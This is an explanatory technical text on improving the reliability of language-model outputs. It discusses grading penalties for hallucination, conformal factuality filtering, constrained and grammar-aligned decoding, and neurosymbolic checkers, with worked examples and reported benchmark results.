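Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns 0. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine grade this way. The exception, WildBench, gives partial credit for abstaining, but this may be less than it gives for a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

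On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, but it also answered slightly fewer questions correctly.

The proposed solution is to subtract a penalty for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. If the penalty is L and the answer is right with probability p, the expected score is

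p − (1 − p)L

This is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). Answering is therefore worthwhile above 50 per cent confidence with a penalty of 1, above 75 per cent with a penalty of 3, and above 90 per cent with a penalty of 9. Some school examinations have used such penalties for the same reason.

In the 2026 paper, the researchers tested how grading affected a simple safeguard. The model answered each question twice, judged whether the two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. This reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced their accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved the score at every penalty level, including zero, where the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. The safeguard can't catch an error that the model makes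 both times.

### Objections to the incentive argument

The experiment shows that the scoring rule can determine whether a safeguard looks worthwhile, but not that public tests are the main reason models guess. A company can penalise wrong answers in its own training whatever the leaderboards reward, and GPT-5-mini's frequent abstentions suggest that OpenAI had already done something similar. Testing the explanation properly would require training similar models under different grading rules and comparing how often they guess.

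Others maintain that hallucination is inevitable, partly because of limits on what any program can compute. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* rejects this because a model can abstain, though it accepts that accuracy will never reach 100 per cent because some questions are unanswerable. The database example supports OpenAI's view, but few people would want to replace a language model with such a limited program. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis and colleagues showing that, for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. It remains unclear how many useful answers a model must give up to avoid a given number of false ones, and the theorems don't settle this for any particular product.

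Search engines and documents can supply facts the model lacks, but if the search finds nothing, ordinary grading still rewards a guess. A single penalty also can't reflect how much harm different errors do. Kalai and colleagues note that making up the meaning of an acronym is less serious than making up the weight limit of a lift. They recommend stating the penalty partly because nobody can agree on the right one for every use.

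### Removing the doubtful claims from an answer

Refusing to answer can waste a lot of correct information. A biography may contain nine true claims and one false one, and deleting the false one would be better than withholding the whole text. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, do this with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that turns rough confidence scores into a known error rate. The procedure is as follows:

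1. Collect n questions of the kind that users ask, run the model on them, and have a person mark each claim in its answers as true or false.
2. Give each claim a confidence score.
3. For each answer, find the lowest cut-off that works, meaning that every claim scoring at or above it is true.
4. Choose an error allowance α, sort the n cut-offs from low to high, and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
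5. In each new answer, delete all claims that score below this cut-off.

Suppose an answer has four claims with scores of 5, 4, 2 and 1, and only the claim with a score of 2 is false. The lowest whole-number cut-off that removes the false claim is 3, which also removes the true claim with a score of 1. With 99 such answers and an error allowance of 10 per cent, the system uses the 90th smallest of their cut-offs, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90.

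A new answer also has a lowest cut-off that works, although nobody knows what it is. The proof assumes that the 99 old cases and the new one are *exchangeable*, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new answer's cut-off is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being among the 90 lowest, in which case the system's cut-off is high enough to delete every false claim. The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are poor, but the system then has to delete more true claims to meet it.

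Mohri and Hashimoto used GPT-4 to write the answers, split them into claims and recombine the claims that were kept. To score a claim, they generated five more answers to the same question and counted how many contained it. They tested the method on 50 questions from each of three collections. An answer counted as correct only if it contained no false or unverifiable claim.

| Type of question | Correct answers before | Correct answers after | Claims removed |
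|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | about 25% | about 80% | about half |
| Google search questions | 78% | 93% | about a quarter |
| Mathematics problems | about 75% | about 90% | about a tenth |

The shortened biography of Michael Valpy, a Canadian journalist, still named his newspaper and mentioned his books and teaching, but it had lost his date and place of birth and a claim about award nominations. Most of the biographies lost about half their claims. The system could instead have reached its target by deleting some answers completely and leaving the rest alone, because an empty answer contains no false claims and counts as correct.

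The method scores each claim separately, which suits biographies better than mathematics. If the system deletes one step of a solution, a later step may be true but no longer follow from the remaining steps. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) adapts the method to reasoning.

### What the conformal guarantee covers

The 90 per cent is an average over all the cases that might arise. Suppose half the users ask about famous people and half about obscure ones. The system could meet the guarantee with 98 per cent right answers for the first group and 82 per cent for the second. Someone who asks only about obscure people would then see almost twice as many wrong answers as promised. A company could calibrate the two groups separately, but it would need marked answers for each, and the same problem could arise in the smaller groups within them.

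The guarantee also averages over the choice of calibration questions. A company that happens to pick 99 easy ones will get a cut-off that is too low and keep using it. With 99 questions and a 10 per cent allowance, the true success rate varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Mohri and Hashimoto calibrated on 25 questions and tested on 25, and found a standard deviation of about 9 points over many random splits. Much of that variation probably comes from the small number of test questions.

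Exchangeability fails if users start asking different questions. If 10 per cent of the original questions needed a higher cut-off than the one in use, but 40 per cent of the new ones do, only 60 per cent of the answers will be correct, and nothing in the system's output will show the change. Mohri and Hashimoto's experiment couldn't reveal this problem because they split each set of questions at random, which made the two halves exchangeable. To detect such a change, a company has to keep marking new answers by hand, and users will already have acted on other answers by the time it has marked enough.

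## Forcing outputs into a fixed form

*Constrained decoding* guarantees the form of a model's output, whatever the prompt. A program can decide exactly whether a text is a valid date or list, so it can also stop the model from writing anything else. Unlike a conformal guarantee, this guarantee doesn't depend on a sample of marked answers. Many companies that host models offer the method as "structured outputs".

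The most common fixed form is JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data. A *schema* defines which fields a JSON text must contain and what may go in each. A simple invoice schema might require one field, "total", that holds a whole number, so `{"total": 420}` would satisfy it.

### How the mask works

Before the model runs, software compiles the schema into an automaton, a simple machine that moves from state to state as it reads characters. For the small invoice, the first state accepts only an opening brace, later states accept the field's name, and another accepts digits until a closing brace ends the text. If the format allows brackets inside brackets, the automaton also keeps a list of those still open, which lets it balance parentheses at any depth. GPT-5.2 made its first mistake on that task at 11 characters.

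The software then repeats these steps for every token:

1. The network computes its probabilities as usual.
2. The automaton identifies the tokens that could still lead to a valid string.
3. The software sets the probability of every other token to 0, which is called masking.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, picks a token and moves the automaton forward.

If p(t) is the model's probability for token t, and Z is the total probability of all the allowed tokens, an allowed token's new probability is

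q(t) = p(t)/Z

Suppose the text so far is `{"total":` and the model gives "about" a probability of 0.6, "420" 0.3 and "450" 0.1. The mask removes "about", which leaves a total probability Z of 0.4. Dividing by Z raises "420" to 0.75 and "450" to 0.25.

The proof that this works is short. At the start, some valid string is possible. Every allowed token keeps at least one possible, and the mask permits the end marker only when the string is complete, so any text that reaches its end marker is valid. This holds for every prompt and every set of weights, provided that the automaton matches the schema and the software applies the mask correctly.

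However, generation can stop before the end marker. Servers limit the number of tokens in a response, and a response that reaches the limit might end with `{"customer": "Hill Ltd", "tot`. This could have become valid JSON, but a standard JSON parser will reject it, so the receiving program has to check whether the model finished. A schema can prevent the problem by capping the length of every field and list, as long as the longest valid output fits within the server's limit.

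### When tokens and grammar symbols don't match

Formats such as programming languages have a *grammar*, a set of rules for combining symbols like numbers, brackets and operation names. A model's tokens often don't line up with these symbols. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that begins the operation `bvand` with the tokens "b" and "v". The parser, which applies the grammar, can't proceed until the symbol is complete, but the lexer, which groups characters into symbols, can already narrow the options to `bvand`, `bvlshr` and `bvor`.

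One token can also contain several symbols. For example, `"},` ends a piece of text, closes an object and signals that another item follows. The software must check whether the grammar allows all three in a row, and it must do this kind of check for every token in the vocabulary at every step. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes a way to do most of this work before the model runs, by computing which sequences of symbols each token could produce from each state of the lexer.

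### How masking distorts the choice

A mask can change which valid output the model is most likely to produce. Suppose the only valid strings are Ax and By, and the model's first token is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1. After A, it writes x with probability 0.01, while after B it always writes y. Without a mask, it produces Ax with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and By with probability 0.1. With a mask, x is the only token allowed after A, so the probability of Ax rises to 0.9 while that of By stays at 0.1.

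The mask doesn't affect the first token, because both A and B can begin a valid string. The software picks A 90 per cent of the time. After A, x is the only token allowed, and rescaling raises its probability from 0.01 to 1.

| | Ax | By | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 0.9% | 10% | 89.1% |
| No mask, invalid outputs discarded | 8.3% | 91.7% | 0 |
| Mask | 90% | 10% | 0 |

Greedy decoding with the mask would give Ax every time, although the model's own probabilities favour By by 11 to 1.

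Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) observed the same effect in a real model in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. They asked Mixtral for a binary string ending in 1, which it produces about 90 per cent of the time. They then used a mask to enforce a grammar that accepts only 00000 and any five-digit string starting with 1. With the mask, only 30 per cent of the strings ended in 1, because every string that began with 0 had to continue to 00000.

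### Grammar-aligned decoding

*Grammar-aligned decoding* aims to produce the middle row of the table, which is the model's own distribution restricted to valid strings. Park and colleagues show that the probability of the next token t after a text w should be proportional to

p(t | w) × c(wt)

where c(wt) is the probability that the model, running without a mask, would complete wt into a valid string. In the example, c is 0.01 for A and 1 for B, which gives the correct weights of 0.009 and 0.1. Ordinary masking treats c as 1 whenever it is above 0.

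Computing c exactly means adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, and there are usually far too many. The simplest way around this is to run the model without a mask and discard invalid outputs until a valid one appears. This gives exactly the right distribution but can be very slow. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 2 of the 500 test scripts Llama-3.1-8B generated for a database program were valid.

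Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, learns c from earlier outputs. It starts with ordinary masking and records how much probability the mask removes. After it produces Ax once, it has recorded that the mask removed 99 per cent of the probability after A, so it lowers c for A to 0.01. The next output then has a 92 per cent chance of being By. Real grammars have many more branches to explore. On one programming problem, ASAp gave a correct solution in 1,588 of 2,000 attempts, compared with 12 for masking. On another, where it was still far from the right distribution after 2,000 attempts, it did worse than masking, with 69 correct solutions against 363.

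Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues instead start from one valid output, cut it at a random point and generate a new ending under the mask. They then use the model's probabilities to decide whether to keep the old version or the new one. Every version is valid, and the distribution approaches the right one as the number of rounds grows, but each round requires generating more text.

A faster approach is to estimate c with a small statistical model. Özgü and colleagues trained one on 1,000 unmasked outputs for each grammar, with the parser state, lexer state and candidate token as inputs. Their method took an average of 2.52 seconds per output, compared with 2.97 for masking and 16.62 for ASAp. With their full database grammar, ASAp needed about 84 minutes for a single output. The small model came closer to the right distribution than masking on 12 of 14 small grammars, but masking did better on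 one of their database queries. The method still guarantees the required form, because the small model only adjusts the probabilities of tokens that the mask allows.

### How often outputs comply

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, measured format compliance in six open models on tests of mathematics, science and logic. Each prompt requested one of four formats, with or without a mask to enforce it. An answer could count as correct even if its format was wrong.

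| Format | Valid, no mask | Valid, mask | Correct, no mask | Correct, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 65.0% | 96.2% | 56.4% | 54.3% |
| XML | 60.7% | 97.0% | 57.4% | 54.5% |
| Markdown | 46.5% | 94.3% | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| LaTeX | 50.5% | 81.4% | 56.8% | 57.0% |
| All | 55.7% | 92.2% | 57.3% | 55.7% |

The masks made a large difference, but every output would have been valid if the guarantee had held. For the 7.8 per cent that were invalid, either one of the proof's conditions must have failed or the validity test must have differed from the grammar used for the masks.

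A mismatch of this kind can also go unnoticed. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) distinguishes three levels of support for a schema. *Declared coverage* means only that the software accepts the schema without an error. *Empirical coverage* means that the outputs in a test complied with the schema. *True coverage*, the only level that supports a guarantee, means that the mask allows exactly the outputs that the schema allows. Suppose a schema limits an invoice total to 10,000, but the software ignores upper limits. The schema would have declared coverage, and also empirical coverage if no test invoice exceeded the limit, but the software would still allow a total of 20,000.

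### Whether strict formats harm reasoning

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) reported that strict formats could make models worse at reasoning, though they helped with some classification tasks. When a model answered freely and a second step converted the answer to the required format, most models' performance barely dropped. The company dottxt replied that the comparison was unfair because the two conditions differed in more than the mask.

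Lee and colleagues separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. Without a format, their six models answered 61.5 per cent of the questions correctly. Asking for a format reduced this to 57.3 per cent, and enforcing it with the mask reduced it by only another 1.6 points. Most of the loss therefore came from the prompt. Three newer commercial models lost little or no accuracy when asked for a format, so the loss doesn't seem inevitable.

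One reason for the loss may be that a format leaves the model less room to reason. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on hard mathematics problems. The model answered 60 per cent correctly when it reasoned step by step, 51 per cent in the provider's JSON mode, and 34 per cent when the prompt contained a long schema. In a mode that forces the model to fill in the inputs of a function, the median response fell from 752 tokens to 328 because models did not reason before filling them in.

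Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, defend masking by proving that it can't make the correct answer less likely, provided that answer is valid and the model's reasoning stays the same. Masking divides the answer's probability by Z at each step, and Z is never more than 1. The earlier example is consistent with this theorem: if By is the correct answer, its probability is 10 per cent with or without the mask. But discarding invalid outputs would have raised it to 92 per cent, so the theorem doesn't show that masking is the best way to get a valid answer.

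In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, masking the final answer consistently improved accuracy when the prompt was the same. Lee and colleagues found a small loss, but the two groups scored answers differently. Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if a program couldn't extract it, so fixing the format with the mask raised measured accuracy. Their proof also doesn't cover masking the reasoning, which Lee and colleagues' models had to write in the required format.

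The largest gains came from masks that used knowledge of the task. One test asked for the last letters of four names, so the mask allowed only answers of exactly four letters. Applying it to the step that extracts the final answer raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 86.8 to 89.9 per cent.

Some models become much less accurate with particular masks. With an XML mask, GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy in mathematics fell by 59 points because it filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" rather than answers. A JSON mask caused no such drop. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), a much larger model, Hermes-4-405B, produced correct data on the first attempt 92.5 per cent of the time in plain JSON but only 35.0 per cent with a mask. A developer therefore has to test each combination of model and format. Letting the model reason freely and masking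 only the final answer seems the safest default, though a separate formatting step requires a second model call.

### Constraining the types in a program

A grammar can guarantee that a program has matching brackets, but the program may still divide a name by a number. Many programming languages prevent such mistakes with *types*, which record whether a value is a number, text or something else. The compiler, which prepares the program to run, rejects it if it uses a value of the wrong type.

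*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) extends masking to TypeScript's type rules. This is harder than following a grammar, because a value of the wrong type may still lead to one of the right type. If a program needs a number and `customer` is a string, the model cannot stop after `customer`, but it can continue to `customer.length`, the number of characters in the string. The software therefore has to work out which types each unfinished expression can still lead to.

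Across several models, this more than halved the number of compilation errors and increased the number of programs that worked correctly. But a function can have correct types and still subtract tax from a bill instead of adding it. Ruling out that error requires a proof about what the program does.

### A valid invoice with a wrong total

Suppose a company uses a model to turn orders into invoices, with a schema that requires a list of items and a total. The model produces this:

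```json
{
  "customer": "Hill Ltd",
  "items": [
    {"name": "desk", "quantity": 2, "price": 150},
    {"name": "lamp", "quantity": 3, "price": 40}
  ],
  "total": 450
}
```

Every field is present and has the right type, so the invoice satisfies the schema. But two desks cost 300 and three lamps cost 120, so the total should be 420. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls this kind of failure "wrong answer, valid schema". A JSON schema can limit the total to a range, but it cannot require one field to equal the sum of others.

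A schema can hide the fact that information is missing. If an order doesn't give the price of a lamp, the model's most likely answer might be "unknown". A mask that allows only numbers removes that answer and forces the model to supply a figure, which the receiving program can't distinguish from a real price. The schema should therefore allow an empty value wherever information may be missing. However, this can lead the model to leave out information that is present. In *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023), the grammar for extracting facts from a text allowed an empty answer, and LLaMA-13B's top-ranked output was always empty until the researchers adjusted the ranking for length.

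A few lines of code could recompute the invoice's total and reject 450. But if Hill Ltd had ordered three desks, an invoice for two desks with a total of 420 would pass that check too. To find the mistake, someone would have to compare the invoice with the order.

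## Combining language models with symbolic programs

In the invoice for Hill Ltd, the model wrote a total of 450 for items that add up to 420. The company could avoid this mistake by asking the model for a short program and running it to calculate the total. This is a simple form of *neurosymbolic AI*, which combines a trained neural network with explicit symbols, rules or programs. The network handles language or images, for which nobody can write complete rules. The symbolic part follows exact steps, so people can inspect it and sometimes prove it correct.

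What such a system can guarantee depends on where the symbolic part sits. It can be:

- a tool that the model calls, such as a program interpreter
- a solver that works out the answer from the model's translation of a problem
- a checker that accepts or rejects the model's proposals
- a set of rules built into the network or its training

### Letting the model write a program

Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, had a model write its reasoning as a program in Python, a common programming language. The prompt contains a few questions, each followed by a program that solves it. The model writes a similar program for the new question, and a Python interpreter runs it. For the invoice, the program could be:

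```python
desks = 2 * 150
lamps = 3 * 40
total = desks + lamps
```

The researchers tested the method with Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, on the word problems in GSM8K. Codex solved 72.0 per cent by writing programs and 65.6 per cent by reasoning in words. When the researchers replaced one number in each question with a random number of up to seven digits, accuracy fell to 61.2 per cent with programs and 23.1 per cent with words. The reasoning in words was nearly identical before and after the change in 16 of the 25 questions they compared, so the main problem was arithmetic.

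Python makes no mistakes with whole numbers of this size, so the remaining failures must come mostly from wrong programs or flawed questions. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that "an interpreter faithfully executes a wrong program". In another of Gao and colleagues' tests, the question lists objects and asks how many are vegetables. The model picks out the vegetables and Python adds up the quantities. This raised accuracy from 73.0 to 96.7 per cent, but Python can't detect when the model leaves out a vegetable.

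Many current chatbots can run code, but the model usually determines when they do. If it answers without running code, the interpreter's reliability doesn't affect the answer.

### Translating a problem for a solver

A program states how to reach the answer, while a solver needs only an exact description of the problem. Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), in *Logic-LM*, combined language models with four solvers for different kinds of problem. Their system works in three steps:

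1. The model translates the problem into the solver's formal language. For five books on a shelf, "the blue book is to the right of the yellow book" becomes blue > yellow, where each colour stands for a position from 1 to 5.
2. The solver works out what follows, using a deterministic procedure.
3. A fixed rule or a language model turns the result back into ordinary words.

If the solver can't run the translation, the system falls back on the model's own step-by-step reasoning. The table gives the results for GPT-4. PrOntoQA and ProofWriter consist mostly of computer-generated deductions. Experts wrote the FOLIO problems, and AR-LSAT comes from the American law school admission test.

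| Test | Accuracy, step by step in words | Accuracy, Logic-LM | Translations that ran | Accuracy when they ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 98.8% | 83.2% | 100% | 83.2% |
| ProofWriter | 68.1% | 79.7% | 99.0% | 79.6% |
| FOLIO | 70.6% | 78.9% | 79.9% | 80.4% |
| LogicalDeduction | 75.3% | 87.6% | 100% | 87.6% |
| AR-LSAT | 35.1% | 43.0% | 32.6% | 60.0% |

Logic-LM did better on four of the five tests. On ProofWriter, its advantage was greatest for the longest deductions, probably because a problem that takes more steps to solve isn't much harder to translate. On PrOntoQA, about a sixth of the answers were wrong even though every translation ran.

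The researchers also gave the solver's error messages back to the model so that it could try again. On AR-LSAT, this raised the share of translations that ran from 32.6 to 39.8 per cent, but accuracy on the translations that ran fell from 60.0 to 58.8 per cent. An error message can help the model correct the grammar of a formula but not its meaning. In one problem, GPT-4 mistranslated "below" as "above" and wrote Dan > Eve, but the solver reported no error because the formula was grammatical.

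### A refund claim, step by step

Suppose an airline has this rule: "You can claim a refund if your flight leaves at least 5 hours late, unless you travelled on it. We give no other refunds." In logical form, this is

refund ↔ (delay ≥ 5 ∧ ¬travelled)

where ↔ means "exactly when", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

A customer writes, "My flight left 6 hours late, so I went home. Can I have my money back?" The model translates the facts into delay = 6 and ¬travelled. To check whether a refund follows, the solver adds ¬refund and searches for values that make all the formulas true together. No such values exist, because the rule makes refund true whenever the delay is 6 and the customer didn't travel. This proves that the airline owes the refund.

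Now suppose the model overlooked the words after "unless" when it translated the rule, and wrote

refund ↔ delay ≥ 5

Another customer waited 6 hours and then took the flight. The solver proves from this formula that she is also owed a refund. That answer is wrong under the airline's actual rule, but rechecking the deduction would not reveal the error because the deduction is valid.

An error in translating the question can cause the same problem. If a flight left 3 hours late and arrived 6 hours late, the model might write delay = 6, although the rule is about departure. The solver would then approve the refund even if the rule itself were correct.

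The solver guarantees only the step from the formulas to the verdict. Someone has to establish separately that the formulas mean the same as the policy and the question. If a model translates 95 per cent of questions correctly, the solver's proof supports the answers to those questions, but the proof can't be used to tell which questions they are.

### Letting the model guess and a program check

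In Blocks World, a standard test of planning, the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one at a time. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, let a language model guess a plan and use exact programs to test it:

1. The model reads the problem and writes a plan.
2. A program called VAL follows the plan through a formal description of the domain, which states when each action is possible and what it changes.
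3. If an action is impossible or the plan misses its goal, the system adds the error to the prompt and the model tries again.
4. The system returns a plan only when every "hard critic", meaning every check of correctness, has accepted it. "Soft critics", which can be language models, judge matters such as style.

GPT-4 alone solved about 34 per cent of the Blocks World problems. With feedback from VAL, the success rate rose to 82 per cent within 15 rounds. For the other 18 per cent, the system returned no plan rather than a wrong one. An exact checker such as VAL needs only one of the attempts to be right, whereas voting needs the right answer to be the most common one. If every attempt had an independent 34 per cent chance of success, 15 attempts would have solved 99.8 per cent of the problems, so some problems must have been much harder for the model than others.

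The system solved only about 10 per cent of problems in Mystery Blocks World, the same puzzle with the names of the actions and objects disguised. A conventional planning program does equally well on both versions. Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that language models retrieve roughly suitable plans instead of working them out. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, so these success rates are out of date, but VAL's guarantee doesn't depend on which model wrote the plan.

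The benefit of checking a language model's outputs depends on using an exact checker. When GPT-4 checked its own solutions to graph-colouring problems, it performed worse than without checking, because it failed to recognise correct solutions and then produced wrong ones.

The domain description also has to be right. If it leaves out that one block is too heavy for the robot, VAL will accept plans that the robot can't carry out. But people can write and examine this description once for each domain, while Logic-LM needs a new translation for every problem.

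Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that a conventional planner, where one exists, can be orders of magnitude more efficient. They see more use for their method in problems such as travel planning, where some requirements are hard to formalise. On a test of such problems, the best prompting strategies with GPT-3.5-Turbo succeeded 0.7 per cent of the time. Adding critics for budgets and other constraints improved performance about sixfold.

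### Building rules into the training

*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) puts a neural network inside a logic program. In the main example, the system takes images of two handwritten digits and has to output their sum. The researchers supplied the rule for addition, and the network had to learn to read the digits from pairs labelled only with their sum.

Suppose the network gives the first image a probability of 0.9 of being a 3 and 0.1 of being an 8. For the second image, it gives 0.8 to 5 and 0.2 to 6. The logic program adds the digits in each combination and multiplies their probabilities:

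| | Second digit is 5 (0.8) | Second digit is 6 (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| First digit is 3 (0.9) | Sum 8, probability 0.72 | Sum 9, probability 0.18 |
| First digit is 8 (0.1) | Sum 13, probability 0.08 | Sum 14, probability 0.02 |

If the correct sum is 8, training adjusts the network to increase the 0.72, which makes it more likely to read these images as 3 and 5. Over many pairs, the network learns to recognise single digits. It can then help to add longer numbers without further training, because the rule for addition is already exact. But if the network reads a 3 as an 8, the program will give the exact sum of the wrong digits. The guarantee again covers only what happens after the translation, which here is from images to digits.

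*Logic Tensor Networks* (2016) makes the rules themselves approximate, so that a network can learn from them. Each statement has a degree of truth between 0 and 1, which a neural network computes. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) gives the formula for a rule that should hold in all of n cases, where uᵢ is its degree of truth in case i:

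truth of the rule = 1 − ((1/n) Σᵢ (1 − uᵢ)ᵖ)^(1/p)

For example, a bank might require a verified income for every approved loan. If this is true to degrees 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 for three loans, the rule scores 0.7 with p = 1, which is the average, and 0.59 with p = 2. Higher values of p bring the score closer to 0.3, the worst case. The network is trained to raise the score, but because the rule only influences training, the network can still break it on a new loan.

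These methods are also hard to apply to existing language models, because they usually require changes to the network or its training.

### Checking a chatbot's answers against a written policy

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool companies can use to check their chatbots' answers to questions about written policies. Amazon now offers it as a service called Automated Reasoning checks.

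In the first stage, a language model translates the policy into variables and logical rules. One 274-page document became 1,467 rules. Experts can then inspect the rules in simplified English, test them and correct them, but this step is optional.

In the second stage, three language models separately translate each of the chatbot's answers. Each translation contains premises, such as the customer's circumstances, and a conclusion. A solver tests whether the translations agree in meaning, even if their formulas look different. By default all three must agree, or the system reports that the translation is ambiguous. The solver then compares the answer with the policy and gives one of four verdicts:

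- *Impossible*: the premises contradict the policy.
- *Invalid*: the conclusion contradicts the policy and the premises.
- *Valid*: the conclusion follows from them.
- *Satisfiable*: the conclusion could be true or false.

The system looks for contradictory premises first because any conclusion follows from a contradiction. For example, one airline's policy denied refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, but a later section made an exception for passengers whom the airline had refused to board. The model translated these as two separate rules, without making the second an exception to the first. A solver could then have proved both that a passenger who was refused boarding was owed a refund and that she wasn't. The system returned "Impossible" and identified the two rules so a person could correct them.

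The solver can also find answers that language models miss. In a later version of the paper, An, Bayless and colleagues describe a park with complicated entry fees. A pensioner with $35.40 wants to visit in the low season, and a chatbot says that this isn't enough. Entry costs $35.75 with the full pensioner's discount, but buying 15 credits for $9 and accepting a smaller discount brings the total down to $35.34. The solver found this combination, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both judged the chatbot's answer correct.

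### What 99 per cent soundness means

Bayless and colleagues reported a "soundness" above 99 per cent. In logic, a sound checker never accepts a false claim, but they use the word for a rate:

soundness = 1 − (wrong answers approved / all decisions)

In the later version, the researchers ran the checker three times on each of 563 answers, for a total of 1,689 decisions. The answer was correct in 1,131 of these and wrong in 558. The checker approved 10 wrong answers, so its soundness was 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4 per cent. It also failed to approve 962 of the 1,131 correct answers, or 85 per cent. An and colleagues acknowledge that a checker that rejected everything would have a soundness of 100 per cent, and they also report the share of correct answers approved.

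They compared their checker with language models acting as judges and with LINC, an earlier system that also translates text into logic.

| Method | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's checker, three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 5.6% |
| Amazon's checker, one translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% |
| Language model as judge, three votes agree | 366 | 30 | 7.6% |
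| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 7.3% |
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 1.3% |

Requiring three matching translations prevented 17 wrong approvals but also 148 correct ones. Customers need to know how often approved answers are wrong, and by this measure Amazon's checker is only slightly better than a language model acting as judge. LINC made one wrong approval but couldn't formalise the text in 696 of the 1,689 cases.

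The share in the last column also depends on how often the chatbot answers correctly. In this test, two-thirds of its answers were correct. If only half had been, about 11 per cent of the answers approved by the same checker would have been wrong.

The researchers argue that a low approval rate is acceptable because a rejected answer can go to a person or back to the chatbot for revision. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9 to 46 per cent. Repeated revision also gives a wrong answer more chances to pass, though the checker seems fairly resistant to this. For 14 questions that the source documents didn't answer, it approved only one response after up to ten rounds, while the language models acting as judges approved between 9 and 14.

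The main test used translated policies that nobody had corrected. In a smaller test, people spent several hours correcting the translated rules for an airline's refunds. This raised the share of correct answers approved from 25.0 to 45.5 per cent and reduced the number of wrong answers approved from two to none. But the test had only 18 wrong answers, too few to rule out the checker approving about 15 per cent of wrong answers in practice. The people correcting the rules had also run some of the same tests.

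### Why matching translations can still be wrong

Comparing translations catches an error only if the models don't all make it. If a policy is ambiguous, three models may all translate it the same way, which may not be what the company intended. Under the airline's policy, a passenger "may be entitled" to a refund after a delay of 5 hours, but only the airline can clarify whether that includes someone who took the delayed flight.

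Ambiguity is common even in tests of translation. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) compares the meanings of several translations and uses the differences to guide the models towards a single formula. Its developers first removed 48.43 per cent of the examples in existing tests because of ambiguities and inconsistencies. Their system got 96.4 and 100 per cent right on two of the remaining sets, but real policies contain unclear sentences like the ones removed.

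*FOL-Proof* (2026) derives possible readings of a sentence from a linguistic analysis and certifies a translation that is logically equivalent to at least one of them. If the check is inconclusive, it can abstain. For example, "Pensioners and students with a card travel free" leaves open whether pensioners need a card, and a translation of either reading could pass. The certificate also relies on the assumption that every reading the program derives is legitimate.

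People can review the formulas, but Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, expects the reviewers to become the weak point. He is writing about software, where many programmers who work with AI accept its changes without reading them. He argues that if a system keeps asking such people to confirm specifications and resolve ambiguities, its guarantee is only as reliable as their review. This is less of a problem for a refund policy that experts review once than for a program whose specification changes every day.

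### Exact rules for some claims, similarity for others

Free text often has no exact translation. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) therefore uses different methods for different parts of a text. The system it describes, HAIMEDA, helps an expert witness in Germany write reports on damaged medical devices.

The system calls the language model only after exact rules confirm that the input is sufficient. To get a description of the damage, the expert must supply the device's category and either its type and serial number, or the party involved and a description of the damage.

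After the model has written a section, the system compares its dates, numbers and identifiers with the source. It accepts 2024-11-03 rewritten as 03.11.2024 but flags a serial number with one wrong character. For whole statements, it uses five measures of similarity to estimate whether the source supports them. The researchers ran 100 tests of each component:

| What the system checks | Method | Invented content detected | Missing content detected |
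|---|---|---|---|
| Required inputs | Exact rules | not applicable | 100% |
| Dates, numbers and identifiers | Pattern matching | 83% | 90% |
| Phrases | Rules about meaning | 76% | 90% |
| Statements | Similarity scores | 72% | 65% |

The comparison is exact, but the result is 83 per cent because the system first has to find the dates and identifiers in the text, and its patterns don't cover every way of writing them. Free statements are harder because a plausible invention can differ from a true statement by one word, as in "the pump failed after the fall" and "the pump failed before the fall".

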